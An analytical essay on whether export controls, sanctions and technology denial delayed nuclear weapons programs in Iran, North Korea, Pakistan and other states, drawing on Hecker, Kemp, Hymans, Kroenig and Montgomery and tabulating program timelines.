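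All this means that inspectors know less about Iran's program, which people easily mistake for progress by Iran. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges in 2021 and of its enriched uranium, which it should normally check every month, in June 2025. The evidence fits two possibilities equally well: Iran is running a small secret plant in the tunnels, or it has a pile of centrifuges there that nobody has unpacked. The regular traffic that the agency saw at the tunnel entrance in satellite images in February 2026 fits either one. Public evidence suggests that Iran's program can do far less than it could in early June 2025.

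The IAEA can no longer verify how many centrifuges Iran has or the size of its enriched uranium stock, and that is still dangerous. While inspectors were visiting Fordow, Iran could not have enriched to 90 percent there without a serious risk that they would notice within weeks. If Iran has kept a few hundred working centrifuges and can reach the uranium at Isfahan, it could now try this with a much better chance of finishing before it is detected. Nobody can give a useful breakout time until the IAEA can verify both figures.

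## Did sanctions slow or strengthen North Korea's program?

The UN Security Council has tightened its sanctions on North Korea many times since 2006, and the country now has an estimated 50 warheads. These facts alone do not show that the sanctions had no effect or helped the program.

The UN sanctions came too late to affect the first bomb. Older export controls may have slowed it, but the clearest delay came from a deal in which North Korea stopped making plutonium for eight years from 1994 in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

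### A reactor that needed few imports

Soviet institutes began training North Korean nuclear scientists in the 1950s. From 1961 to 1965 the Soviet Union helped build a small research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and it supplied the fuel until 1973, according to RUSI's *Evaluating Russian Support for North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. (RUSI, the Royal United Services Institute, is a British defence research institute.)

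Around 1980 North Korea started building a larger reactor at Yongbyon on its own. It copied a 1950s British design that uses graphite and natural uranium, so the reactor needed neither enriched fuel nor the heavy water that India had trouble getting. Salisbury (2024), in *Shopping For Mass Destruction*, a RUSI study of North Korea's foreign purchases, thinks the reactor probably required little imported technology. The reactor started up in 1986 and could make roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

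The reprocessing plant was harder to build. The Soviet Union and China were apparently unwilling to help, so in the early 1980s a North Korean company approached West German firms for equipment, including 50 manipulators for handling radioactive material. American intelligence noticed, and the United States and Britain asked their partners to prevent such purchases. Western governments were already restricting technology exports to communist countries through a Cold War committee called CoCom. North Korea bought what it could in secret. From 1986, Yun Ho-Jin, one of its diplomats at the IAEA in Vienna, arranged trade visits around Europe, and some of the resulting purchases ended up at Yongbyon.

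North Korea had the reprocessing plant working by about 1990. Nobody has shown how much the refused sales delayed it. The delay may not have mattered much, because the reactor had to run for several years before it produced fuel worth reprocessing.

### The 1994 freeze and its collapse

IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992 and found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994, after a crisis in which the United States considered bombing Yongbyon, the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant and stopped building two much larger reactors. In return it was to receive heavy fuel oil and two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material.

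The larger reactors, which North Korea never finished, were probably the most important part of the freeze. In November 2002 the CIA estimated that they could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than thirty bombs by the IAEA's measure.

But the freeze did not stop North Korea from working on enrichment. Salisbury writes that the Khan network gave North Korea about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, and that the country was soon trying to buy centrifuge materials in large quantities. American officials confronted North Korea over this in October 2002, and the United States stopped the oil shipments that winter. By January 2003 North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

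Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thinks ending the agreement was a disastrous American mistake. In *Hinge Points*, he recounts visiting Yongbyon in early 2004, where the plant's director let him hold a sealed glass jar of newly made plutonium. An article published by the Berggruen Institute makes the same case. It says that in October 2002 North Korea had no nuclear weapons and at most a few kilograms of plutonium. The enrichment plant that caused the quarrel was at least three years from operating, according to American intelligence estimates cited in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*.

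Hecker counts at least six such "hinge points" in twenty years. The Arms Control Association's *Hinge Points*, a review of his book, explains his assumption that North Korea has always kept open the options of building weapons for security and trading them away for economic and security gains. He blames hardliners in the Bush administration, above all the State Department official John Bolton. Responsible Statecraft (2023) quotes and agrees with his verdict that "Bolton's hammer" had produced North Korea's bombs.

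The opposite view is that North Korea never meant to honour the deal. The Los Angeles Times article *A Nuclear Dilemma* (January 2003) argues that the deal broke down when North Korea realised that the Bush administration would enforce its inspection terms. The author believed that North Korea had already put undeclared plutonium into bombs, whereas Hecker counts no bombs at that date.

North Korea was probably cheating on enrichment, but this does not undermine Hecker's narrower point about speed. The plutonium plants stayed shut while the agreement lasted, and within months of its collapse North Korea was extracting plutonium again. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates how many bombs North Korea had enough material for at the end of each American presidency. The annual averages are calculated from those estimates.

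| Period | Plutonium production | Bombs' worth of material at the end | Average growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994–2002 | Frozen | None | None |
| 2003–2008 | Restarted, then shut down again in 2007 | 4–6 | Just under 1 a year |
| 2009–2016 | Resumed, with enrichment added | About 25 | About 2.5 a year |
| 2017–2020 | Continued, with more enrichment | About 45 | About 5 a year |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the contrast somewhat overstates the freeze's effect. Much of the plutonium in the first bombs came from fuel that the reactor had burned before 1994. The agreement left that fuel in storage at Yongbyon, so North Korea could use it as soon as the deal ended. The faster growth after 2009 also came largely from enrichment, which North Korea might have pursued in secret even if the agreement had survived. Hecker's belief that North Korea would eventually have traded away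 its whole program is much harder to support than his claim that a flawed deal held back plutonium production.

### Six tests and the sanctions that followed

North Korea has tested six devices. The Security Council answered each test with a resolution, and it passed others after missile and rocket launches.

| Test | Resolution | Some of what it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October 2006 | 14 October 2006 | Ban on nuclear and missile goods |
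| 25 May 2009 | 12 June 2009 | Wider arms embargo, more cargo inspections |
| 12 February 2013 | 7 March 2013 | More banned goods, curbs on bulk cash |
| 6 January 2016 | 2 March 2016 | Ban on sensitive teaching, limits on coal exports |
| 9 September 2016 | 30 November 2016 | Cap on coal exports, halt to most scientific cooperation |
| 3 September 2017 | 11 September 2017 | Ban on joint ventures, limits on oil products |

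The table shows sanctions and tests increasing together. Because the tests prompted the sanctions, the two would have increased together even if the sanctions had no effect on the program. North Korea was also getting better at building weapons throughout these years, and Kim Jong Un became leader in December 2011.

The same reasoning would give sanctions far too much credit after 2017. The Council imposed its toughest measures that year, and North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since. The sixth test produced a much larger explosion than the earlier ones, probably from a hydrogen bomb, so North Korea may have had less need for another. Kim announced a halt to testing in April 2018, as he prepared to meet President Trump, but the enrichment plants kept running. Without access to records like those historians have used for India, we cannot tell from the dates alone what North Korea's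 leaders would have done under lighter sanctions.

### What North Korea's buyers told Park and Walsh

John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT sought better evidence by interviewing defectors over three years whose job had been to evade sanctions for North Korea's state trading companies, which buy goods abroad. They treated the program's purchasing as a business and asked how the companies arranged insurance, finance and contracts. They examined only whether sanctions kept weapons technology out, not whether sanctions changed the government's mind.

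Sanctions raised the cost of doing business with North Korea, according to findings presented in November 2016 and recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016). But instead of refusing the business, private Chinese middlemen asked for higher commissions to cover the risk, which attracted more capable firms. These firms hired other Chinese companies to handle transport and finance. The firms often took most of their payment on delivery, so little money moved early in a deal, when it might have drawn attention.

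The North Korean buyers improved too. They used to make day trips across the border, but after 2009 many moved to Chinese cities with their families. Some had diplomatic status, which let them stay for years and learn the market. Hong Kong's enormous port and Singapore's banks also made it easier to hide illicit deals among ordinary ones.

Park and Walsh found one encouraging side effect of sanctions. Large Chinese financial firms hired compliance staff to keep out North Korean deals because they wanted to do business in New York and Geneva.

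Jonathan Pollack, a Korea specialist at Brookings, objected that Park and Walsh had interviewed only a few people, as far as he knew in 2014, and had to trust their accounts. He also noted that one of the charts of trade with China stopped in 2011, and he thought trade had levelled off since then. He doubted that North Korea could keep paying ever-higher commissions, and asked whether its trading companies were following a common plan or partly making money for themselves.

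China's economic boom makes the finding harder to interpret. North Korea's trade with China rose steeply after Premier Wen Jiabao visited Pyongyang in October 2009, and high coal prices left North Korean companies with plenty of money inside China. Park described North Korea as lucky to have such a neighbour. Chinese firms were becoming more capable anyway, so any foreign buyer with cash would probably have found better middlemen in 2012 than in 2002.

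The study also doesn't compare sanctions with open trade. Without export restrictions, North Korea could have bought directly from manufacturers and avoided paying smugglers a commission. The interviews suggest that tightening a leaky embargo can improve the smuggling network, but they don't show that North Korea got its equipment sooner than it would have without an embargo.

Park and Walsh wanted governments to keep trying. They suggested that China use its anti-corruption laws against middlemen before deals went through, and that governments pay informants. Chinese authorities had just detained the head of Dandong Hongxiang, a company accused of illegal dealings with North Korea. Park pointed out that removing an experienced North Korean buyer also gains time, because the replacement has to learn the market. Walsh complained that governments counted passing a resolution as success, which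 he compared to judging a medicine by the number of prescriptions.

### Was the embargo ever really tried?

Joshua Stanton, an American lawyer who writes about North Korea sanctions, thinks critics have dismissed them too early. In *John S. Park of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks North Korea has …* (2014), he accepts that North Korea had become better at evasion, but writes that the US Treasury was effective against al-Qaeda, Iran and the Medellín drug cartel, which also had clever money launderers. He argues that American sanctions on North Korea were weak and that Washington had left many of its legal powers unused. In *The Myth of Maximum Pressure* (2018), he makes the same criticism of President Trump's campaign, arguing that it had never applied anything close to maximum pressure.

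Stanton's model is the 2005 action against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau that the US Treasury accused of laundering North Korean money. The Macau authorities froze about $25 million, and other banks became wary of North Korean customers. The Diplomat (2016), answering an article by Stanton and a co-author, agrees that the action hurt and infuriated the leadership but calls the claim that it nearly brought down the government an "urban myth". It argues that North Korea's rulers can always take what they need from the rest of the economy, even if ordinary people starve.

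Stanton is right that a badly enforced embargo cannot show what a strict one would do. Stangarone (2021), in *Removing Sanctions on North Korea*, finds that sanctions cut the country's legal income, though they look less effective by other measures. But strict enforcement depends mostly on China, which has never been willing to risk North Korea's collapse. 38 North's *Maximum Pressure Against North Korea, RIP* (2019) argues that the maximum pressure campaign was already falling apart by October 2019, and puts special blame on the Trump administration. The record is therefore much better evidence about the embargo that governments managed to enforce than about a strict one.

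North Korea itself nearly sealed its border in early 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and did not properly reopen it until 2023. Salisbury thinks purchases for the weapons programs slowed, although agents stranded abroad kept trading. Outside estimates of North Korea's bomb material still rose, from about 45 bombs' worth in 2020 to as much as 90 in 2025. Different analysts made the two estimates, so the increase is only approximate. But if the enrichment plants had needed a steady flow of foreign parts, three years of closed borders should have caused more visible trouble.

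### Learning to make centrifuges

In 2013 Joshua Pollack, a security consultant, and Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, presented evidence that North Korea was learning to make its own centrifuge parts. They searched North Korean journals, research reports and patents for work that a centrifuge program would need, such as a steel factory adapting to produce a very strong grade of steel. There was far too much material to read, so they used propaganda, leaders' travel schedules and official commendations to identify the factories the government cared about most. Kemp told MIT News that no single finding meant much, but many related ones together showed an emerging capability.

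The easiest evidence to follow is the photographs in Pollack's *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, a blog post from that year. They show three generations of a machine that shapes metal into thin tubes, including the rotors of the centrifuges that the Khan network supplied. State television showed the machines during factory visits by North Korea's leaders. The 2006 machine looks like a prototype, and those from 2009 and 2013 have computer controls. Pollack could not confirm that any of them had made rotors, since the same machines can make other weapon parts. Kemp thought North Korea could do a few critical jobs on an industrial scale, but had found only laboratory work on others.

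If they were right, export controls would catch less and less. American intelligence would also lose much of its view of the program, because it had judged progress largely by counting imports. Pollack concluded that controls, sanctions and seizures had "probably reached" their "limit of effectiveness". The Institute for Science and International Security, the American research group that also tracks Iran's sites, disagreed. DefenceTalk reports that the institute saw flaws in the analysis and pointed to support from China.

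State television showed the prototype in September 2006, a month before the UN banned nuclear exports to North Korea, so the UN sanctions cannot have started the effort to make these machines. Earlier controls may have. Between 1999 and 2003 Japan tried to stop exports of electrical equipment used to run centrifuges, and at least one attempt to import aluminium tubes for several thousand centrifuges failed.

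Salisbury's 2024 study supports part of Pollack and Kemp's argument. The experts he interviewed thought North Korea, after forty years of effort, could probably make most goods designed specifically for nuclear use at home. These are the hardest goods to buy, so North Korea had the most reason to learn to make them. This is good evidence that denial led North Korea to produce them itself.

But Salisbury calls the programs "far from self-sufficient". North Korea seems to build its centrifuges with advanced machine tools, most of them imported, and it still seeks many dual-use goods abroad. Chinese manufacturers can now probably supply most or all of these goods. He therefore doubts there are many true "chokepoints", meaning goods that exporters could withhold to stop the program. He still thinks controls can slow production, raise costs and reveal what North Korea is trying to buy.

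His evidence of recent nuclear purchases is thin, because governments have seized few nuclear goods on their way to North Korea. The latest well-documented case involves pressure gauges for enrichment plants, bought from a Chinese company in 2013 and 2016. There is more evidence about missiles. Investigators found 290 imported components, most of them American, in the wreckage of a single North Korean missile fired at Ukraine. North Korea's missile factories clearly depend on foreign electronics, but we can't infer from this how much its centrifuge factories import.

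Self-sufficiency also took time. In his history of the enrichment program (38 North, 2020), former IAEA official Olli Heinonen calls the Pakistani centrifuges a "starter kit". North Korea still needed years of research before it could make centrifuges in quantity. Foreign visitors first saw a large enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010, about ten years after the Pakistani centrifuges arrived. Pakistan had taken no longer. North Korea may have had an earlier secret plant, but nothing here suggests that isolation made it unusually fast.

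North Korea's small experimental light-water reactor is a better sign of delay. The country began building it at Yongbyon in 2010 and first ran it in late 2023. The design needs parts that North Korea had little experience of making, such as a pressure vessel. The older reactor, which has a simple British design, had taken about six years. Other priorities may explain some of the difference.

### The program in late 2026

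North Korea is still adding enrichment capacity. In November 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi reported that North Korea had started another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North had four enrichment plants running every day. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists the known or suspected sites as Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. North Korea has shut out inspectors since 2009, so the IAEA relies on satellite images and public sources and cannot count the centrifuges inside the buildings.

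RUSI cites a 2025 estimate that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 90. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in January 2026 that the North could make material for 10 to 20 weapons a year, according to *North Korean Sanctions are not leading to Denuclearization* (2026). That rate would be two to four times the annual average that Hecker's figures imply for 2017–2020. If the material were all uranium, it would have to contain 250 to 500 kilograms of uranium-235 a year by the IAEA's measure. Hecker and Serbin put the country's total stock of highly enriched uranium at about 650 to 900 kilograms in 2020.

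North Korea may use some of the new uranium for submarines instead of bombs. It wants nuclear-powered submarines, and 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North Korea's Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026) notes that their reactors would probably need highly enriched uranium too. Enrichment may therefore remain a bottleneck even as the plants expand.

The UN now watches the embargo much less closely. From 2009 a Panel of Experts investigated breaches and published more than twenty reports. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remain legally binding. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since formed their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

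Russia had a strong motive for the veto. RUSI reports that North Korea has supplied it with about 15 million artillery shells, hundreds of ballistic missiles and launch systems, and 16,000 soldiers for the war in Ukraine. Russia could repay this with nuclear technology, or with money that North Korea can spend on its weapons. RUSI thinks Russia might turn against the program again if it no longer needed the shells and wanted better relations with the West. The two countries do not especially trust each other. Russia was the most frequent target in a 2023 Microsoft report on North Korean hacking of foreign defence industries.

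## How much time do controls cost across all nuclear programs?

About seventeen governments have seriously tried to build nuclear weapons, including India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea. Some of the others faced hardly any technology denial and several failed, so they provide a comparison for these four.

No country in this wider group clearly got the bomb sooner because suppliers refused to sell to it. Programs that started after about 1970, when controls began to tighten, took much longer and failed much more often than earlier ones. Researchers disagree about how much of the slowdown the controls caused, because most of the later programs were also in poorer and worse-governed countries.

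### Kemp's twenty centrifuge programs

Scott Kemp, who studied North Korea's factories with Joshua Pollack, thinks export controls can no longer stop a reasonably competent state from building centrifuges. He interviewed the technical directors of programs in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) also draws on formerly secret American and British government studies.

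Kemp gives his count in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Of the twenty countries that had acquired centrifuges, seventeen started with small, simple machines that export controls barely restrict, and fourteen improved those machines enough to make bomb material without foreign assistance. For the programs with known dates, Kemp found that it took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get from the start of research to a basic centrifuge ready for mass production.

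The teams were small. The American and British programs of 1960 each had at most fifteen technical staff, who knew almost nothing about centrifuges beforehand and had tools like those in a college workshop. They finished in about fifteen months. Australia's program was the slowest, at almost six years, but it never had more than six people. Kemp estimates from a German firm's 1959 price that enough simple centrifuges to make about a bomb's worth of uranium a year would cost less than $10 million in 2012 dollars. The building, piping and control systems might cost more than the centrifuges.

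Most of the teams that worked "without foreign assistance" had read the same American reports. Soviet engineers had perfected the basic centrifuge design in 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of the prisoners, Gernot Zippe, later went to the United States and rebuilt the machine under contract, and the American government released his reports between 1958 and 1960. It then tried to make centrifuge research secret throughout the West, but the reports were already in libraries. Officials understood the danger, and the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) quotes a contractor's judgment that a small secret plant would "not be too difficult" to build.

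Kemp concludes that controls would not have stopped these programs, because a simple centrifuge needs few specialised goods. Under catch-all rules that suppliers adopted in 2004, exporters can block ordinary goods too, but only if they know the buyer has a weapons program. Kemp thinks they often wouldn't know. The United States learned of the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants 34 years after the first large one opened, and Libya's program went undetected for about 16 years.

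The 25-month average covers only the time to a working centrifuge. A state must then build thousands of them, make the gas they spin, run the plant and design a weapon. Kemp thinks mass production takes more effort than the research but is technically easier. Iran's experience suggests it can still be very hard, since its engineers needed 21 years to get one full chain of centrifuges enriching uranium to reactor grade.

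Kemp's sample also consists of countries that succeeded, and many of them, such as Sweden, Japan and the Netherlands, were strong industrial economies. He infers that most developing countries could now do the same because machine tools and published information have improved so much since the 1960s. By contrast, an earlier conference presentation, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and therefore concentrated on buying from abroad.

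Kemp answers that Pakistan and Iran had begun centrifuge work before they received foreign help and would almost certainly have succeeded alone. He thinks A. Q. Khan slowed Pakistan down, because the stolen Urenco design was far more complicated than the machines beginners usually build and the drawings were incomplete. By his count, Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge, while countries that started with the simple type took two on average. He may well be right about the design, but nobody knows how Pakistani engineers would have managed with a simpler one, and they would have been short of trained people either way.

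Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. In a few countries, such as Libya and Iraq, they also hindered governments that were already bad at running research. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, accepts most of Kemp's argument. But in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he points out that controls still delay a state, even if only by a couple of years, because it has to develop the technology itself and fix whatever goes wrong.

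One of Kemp's warnings comes close to the popular idea that denial backfires. The states that turned to the black market got poor designs and were caught because intelligence agencies were watching Khan. If governments close networks like his, Kemp argues, the next state may stick with a simple machine of its own, keep it secret and be more likely to succeed. That would be a real case of denial steering a government away from a mistake and onto a faster route, but it is a prediction, and Kemp names no state that has done this yet.

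### Why did later programs take so long?

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, found in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that bombs had become slower to build, which is surprising if basic centrifuges have become so easy to make. He counted only projects to which a country's top leaders had clearly committed themselves, and he timed each one to its first nuclear test or, for Israel and Pakistan, its first usable weapon.

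Seven governments launched nuclear weapons projects before 1970: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. All seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Ten more governments have launched projects since then. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Brazil, South Korea and Yugoslavia failed, and Iran still has no bomb.

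The difference in success is unlikely to be due to luck. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the seventeen projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about once in 160 tries. The evidence is a little weaker than that suggests, because Hymans chose 1970 as the dividing line after seeing the dates. The seventeen-year average is much less reliable, because it is based on only three countries. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, but Pakistan already had enough uranium for one in 1983. Using the earlier date would lower the average by more than two years.

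Hymans blames slow nuclear programs on poor management. Building a bomb requires thousands of technical decisions, and he thinks projects go well when scientists can make them. In countries with strong, professional civil services, political leaders usually let them. In what Hymans calls "neopatrimonial" governments, where one ruler dominates and officials depend on his favour, leaders tend to interfere, set teams against each other and promote flatterers.

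China and Iraq are his main examples. Mao's China was poor and chaotic, but the general in charge of its bomb project, Nie Rongzhen, protected his scientists from politics. They tested a device in 1964, nine years after the project began and three years ahead of schedule. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars during the 1980s but made no highly enriched uranium. Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant in 1997, but much of it was still in its packing crates when inspectors came to remove it years later.

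Hymans argues that wealth cannot explain the pattern. The countries that failed were richer on average when they began, with an income per person of $5,520 compared with $3,773 for those that succeeded. But income is a poor measure of industrial skill when several of the countries depend on oil revenue.

He also argues that export controls and inspections were too weak to have caused the slowdown. Both were "quite feeble" until the early 1990s, yet projects were already slowing down in the 1970s and 1980s. Iraq's huge program went unnoticed until after the 1991 Gulf War. The argument is good for inspections and for the industrial parts that Iraq and Pakistan bought in Europe, but much weaker for complete plants, which suppliers became reluctant to sell in the 1970s. China, Israel and India had all received reactors or other major plants from foreign governments before 1970. Pakistan lost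 its French reprocessing plant in 1978, and Iran could not get the Germans to return to finish Bushehr in the 1980s. So the most useful help became scarcer at about the time that programs slowed down.

But countries also faced denial before 1970. The United States stopped sharing nuclear technology in 1946, even with Britain, its wartime partner. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. American secrecy may have delayed them, but it can't have been by much. Countries with strong industry and many physicists seem able to withstand a refusal that would cripple a program elsewhere.

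In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), three scholars review the book in which Hymans first made his case. Matthew Fuhrmann notes Hymans's claim that management explains at least as much as export controls and safeguards do. He says the claim may be true but doesn't follow from the analysis, because the case studies barely examine the rival explanations. Hymans replies that other scholars had hardly developed those explanations, so there was little to test.

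Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, doubts that management was even Iraq's main problem. Saddam Hussein left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Iraq was short of skilled technical staff and its industry was weak. Kampani also asks why the same government managed to build missiles and chemical weapons. These objections are serious because export controls worsen shortages of skills and equipment. Bad management and denial may also have multiplied each other's effects, as Kemp suggests for Libya and Iraq.

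Hymans's data therefore cannot rule out export controls as a cause of the slowdown, but they show that controls were not the only cause, since Iraq failed while it was still buying freely from Western companies.

### Does foreign help speed a program up?

Researchers have also studied whether foreign help makes a bomb more likely. If it does, refusing help should make one less likely. They have concentrated on "sensitive" assistance, which covers enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs. States and smugglers gave such help at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002.

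Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, finds that states that received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that this assistance saves a state money and lets it copy a design that already works. Experienced engineers can also pass on skills that manuals don't contain, and the state can finish a plant before other governments have time to object.

Israel is his clearest example. In 1958 it had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israelis observe French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for similar help from the 1960s onwards, but both refused, and Egypt has never had a bomb.

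Kroenig also compared countries statistically from 1945 to 2000, controlling for other causes of proliferation. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, but only three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance, so the result is fragile. Suppliers also do not choose recipients at random. Kroenig finds in *Exporting the Bomb* that strategic interests largely determine who gives help, and one of his conditions for assistance is that supplier and recipient share an enemy. A country with a dangerous enemy has a strong reason to build a bomb even without help. Kroenig's statistics can control for such motives only roughly.

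Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, has reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In an earlier chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, he used statistical tests to argue that foreign help often does little for a nuclear program and can even hinder it. The governments that look for help are often the least able to use it. Foreign equipment is built on unstated assumptions about the buyer's factories, materials and staff, and engineers who did not design a machine have trouble working out why it keeps breaking.

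Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) applies this to the Khan network, which looks like the best case for the view that help speeds programs up. Libya and Iran received a difficult design, worn or broken parts and nobody who could explain them. All the customers also used the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agents knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they followed centrifuge components from the factory and had the ship carrying them to Libya stopped.

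Montgomery calls the net effect a nonproliferation success, which seems too generous. He admits that North Korea chose a better Pakistani design and soon learned to make its parts. He also notes that North Korea's first test used plutonium, so the network did not speed up that test. But enrichment has since become a large part of North Korea's bomb production, and a measure that stops at the first test leaves this out.

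The two researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because their evidence comes from different kinds of help. The Soviet Union and France sent equipment, engineers and training to China and Israel, while Khan mostly sold drawings and parts. Kemp's history fits this distinction. He thinks foreign help produced a useful centrifuge capability sooner only in South Africa and Iraq, where experienced German engineers gave hands-on advice.

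If Kroenig is right, refusing to build a plant for a state that wants a bomb lowers its chance of getting one. Montgomery's findings suggest that a state could be better off without help, but the help that failed was largely what remained on sale after governments with working plants had refused. Iran, for example, lost its Russian centrifuge plant and had to make do with Khan's parts. The findings therefore don't show that refusal is pointless or counterproductive.

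Hymans takes a middle position. He thinks foreign help greatly benefits well-run projects but does much less for badly run ones, and sometimes harms them. On that view, export controls would delay well-run programs most, though those programs are also the most likely to succeed without help.

### Second thoughts and competing sellers

In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues that controls have important effects beyond delaying the first bomb. A refused sale rarely ends a program by itself, but it pushes the program towards slower and more expensive methods. The delay gives leaders more occasions to ask whether the bomb is still worth pursuing. Some will carry on anyway, as Pakistan's did. Others may cut the budget, accept a deal or lose office before the engineers have finished.

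If Koch is right, comparing how long successful programs took will understate what controls achieved. Suppose denial adds five years to each of two programs, and one government gives up during those years while the other goes on to build a bomb. The average will include only the program that succeeded, with its five-year delay, even though denial also kept the other government from ever building a bomb.

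The effect of controls also depends on competition among suppliers. Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), argues that when many suppliers compete, buyers can play them off against one another and obtain technology that each seller would rather withhold. The great powers can restrain this trade, but less effectively when their rivalry is intense. Her argument fits France's long refusal to require full-scope safeguards and Russia's 2024 veto of the UN panel on North Korea.

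"Under export controls" can describe very different situations. A buyer in 1976 who could choose among French, German and American companies was under much less pressure than a buyer in 1996, even though suppliers had agreed on common guidelines by both dates. A study that counts both as "denied" will tend to obscure how strict denial affects a program's timing.

### Printers, satellites and AI

Kemp expects technology to keep eroding the controls. Montgomery's 2025 essay considers this possibility for 3-D printing, artificial intelligence and remote sensing (mainly drones and satellites). He divides the spread of a technology into four stages, in which people get access to it, use it, fit it into their existing systems, and then face their opponents' responses. He thinks most forecasts of runaway proliferation consider only the first stage.

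3-D printing could let a state make centrifuge parts from a digital file, which is much easier to smuggle than a machine. But the operators need considerable skill, and exporters already control some of the metal powders. An order for the right powder might give a program away, as orders for aluminium tubes once did. Printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as ordinary ones. Montgomery says heat probably led to the discovery of North Korea's Kangson site, but Kemp says centrifuge plants have no thermal signature that satellites could use.

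AI could help engineers design and test centrifuge parts quickly, and help analysts find the factories. Montgomery thinks the net effect of all these technologies is likely to be small, because governments have tended to tighten controls after each major failure. His evidence on AI is out of date. He cites a pilot study, published in 2021, in which machine learning failed to spot known proliferation risks in news articles, and AI systems have improved enormously since. His case also relies heavily on the need for practical skill that engineers cannot write down. A good enough AI adviser might supply some of that skill by helping an inexperienced team work out why its machines keep failing.

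Montgomery also asks whether new export controls might draw attention to the value of the technology they cover. A government that had not thought much about a technology might take an interest when others refuse to sell it. This would be another way for denial to increase effort, but he gives no example. It probably mattered little in the nuclear cases, because governments already knew from 1945 that enriched uranium could be used in weapons.

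### How long the main programs took

The table covers thirteen of Hymans's seventeen projects. Start dates are approximate because governments rarely announce the decision to begin. The last column is a rough judgment of how hard suppliers tried to withhold the technology.

| Country | Start | First weapon or end | Years | Main foreign help | Denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists | None |
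| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Spies in the American program | Heavy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Wartime work with the United States | Heavy American secrecy |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | Little | Moderate |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet plant components and training until 1960 | Heavy from the West, then from the Soviet Union |
| Israel | 1958 | 1967 | 9 | French reactor, reprocessing plant and design | Light |
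| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | Light |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1983–1990 | 11–18 | Stolen Urenco designs, Chinese uranium and bomb design | Heavy on plants, patchy on parts |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 | 5 | Some German expertise | Growing |
| North Korea | About 1980 | 2006 | 26 | Soviet training, later Pakistani centrifuges | Heavy |
| Iraq | 1981 | Ended 1991 | 10 | Western components, German engineers | Light until 1990 |
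| Libya | About 1970 | Ended 2003 | 33 | Khan's centrifuges and bomb design | Moderate |
| Iran | About 1985 | No weapon | – | Khan's drawings and parts, Chinese plant drawings | Heavy |

The table shows no simple link between technology denial and how quickly a program progressed. Britain worked under American secrecy throughout and took five years, while Iraq bought widely in Europe and failed after ten. A country's industry and scientists matter more than its access to suppliers.

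A fairer comparison is between countries that were poor when they started. China and India had substantial foreign help and needed nine and ten years. Pakistan and North Korea faced tighter controls and needed longer, even after subtracting the eight years in which North Korea froze its plutonium plants under the 1994 deal. The difference is one to nine years, but each group has only two countries, and China and India were far larger and had many more scientists. China also lost its Soviet help in 1960 and still tested a bomb four years later.

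More data of this kind will not settle how long the delay was. The most useful comparison would be with a poor country that tried to build a bomb after the mid-1970s and could freely buy enrichment and reprocessing plants, but no such country exists because suppliers became more careful with all buyers.

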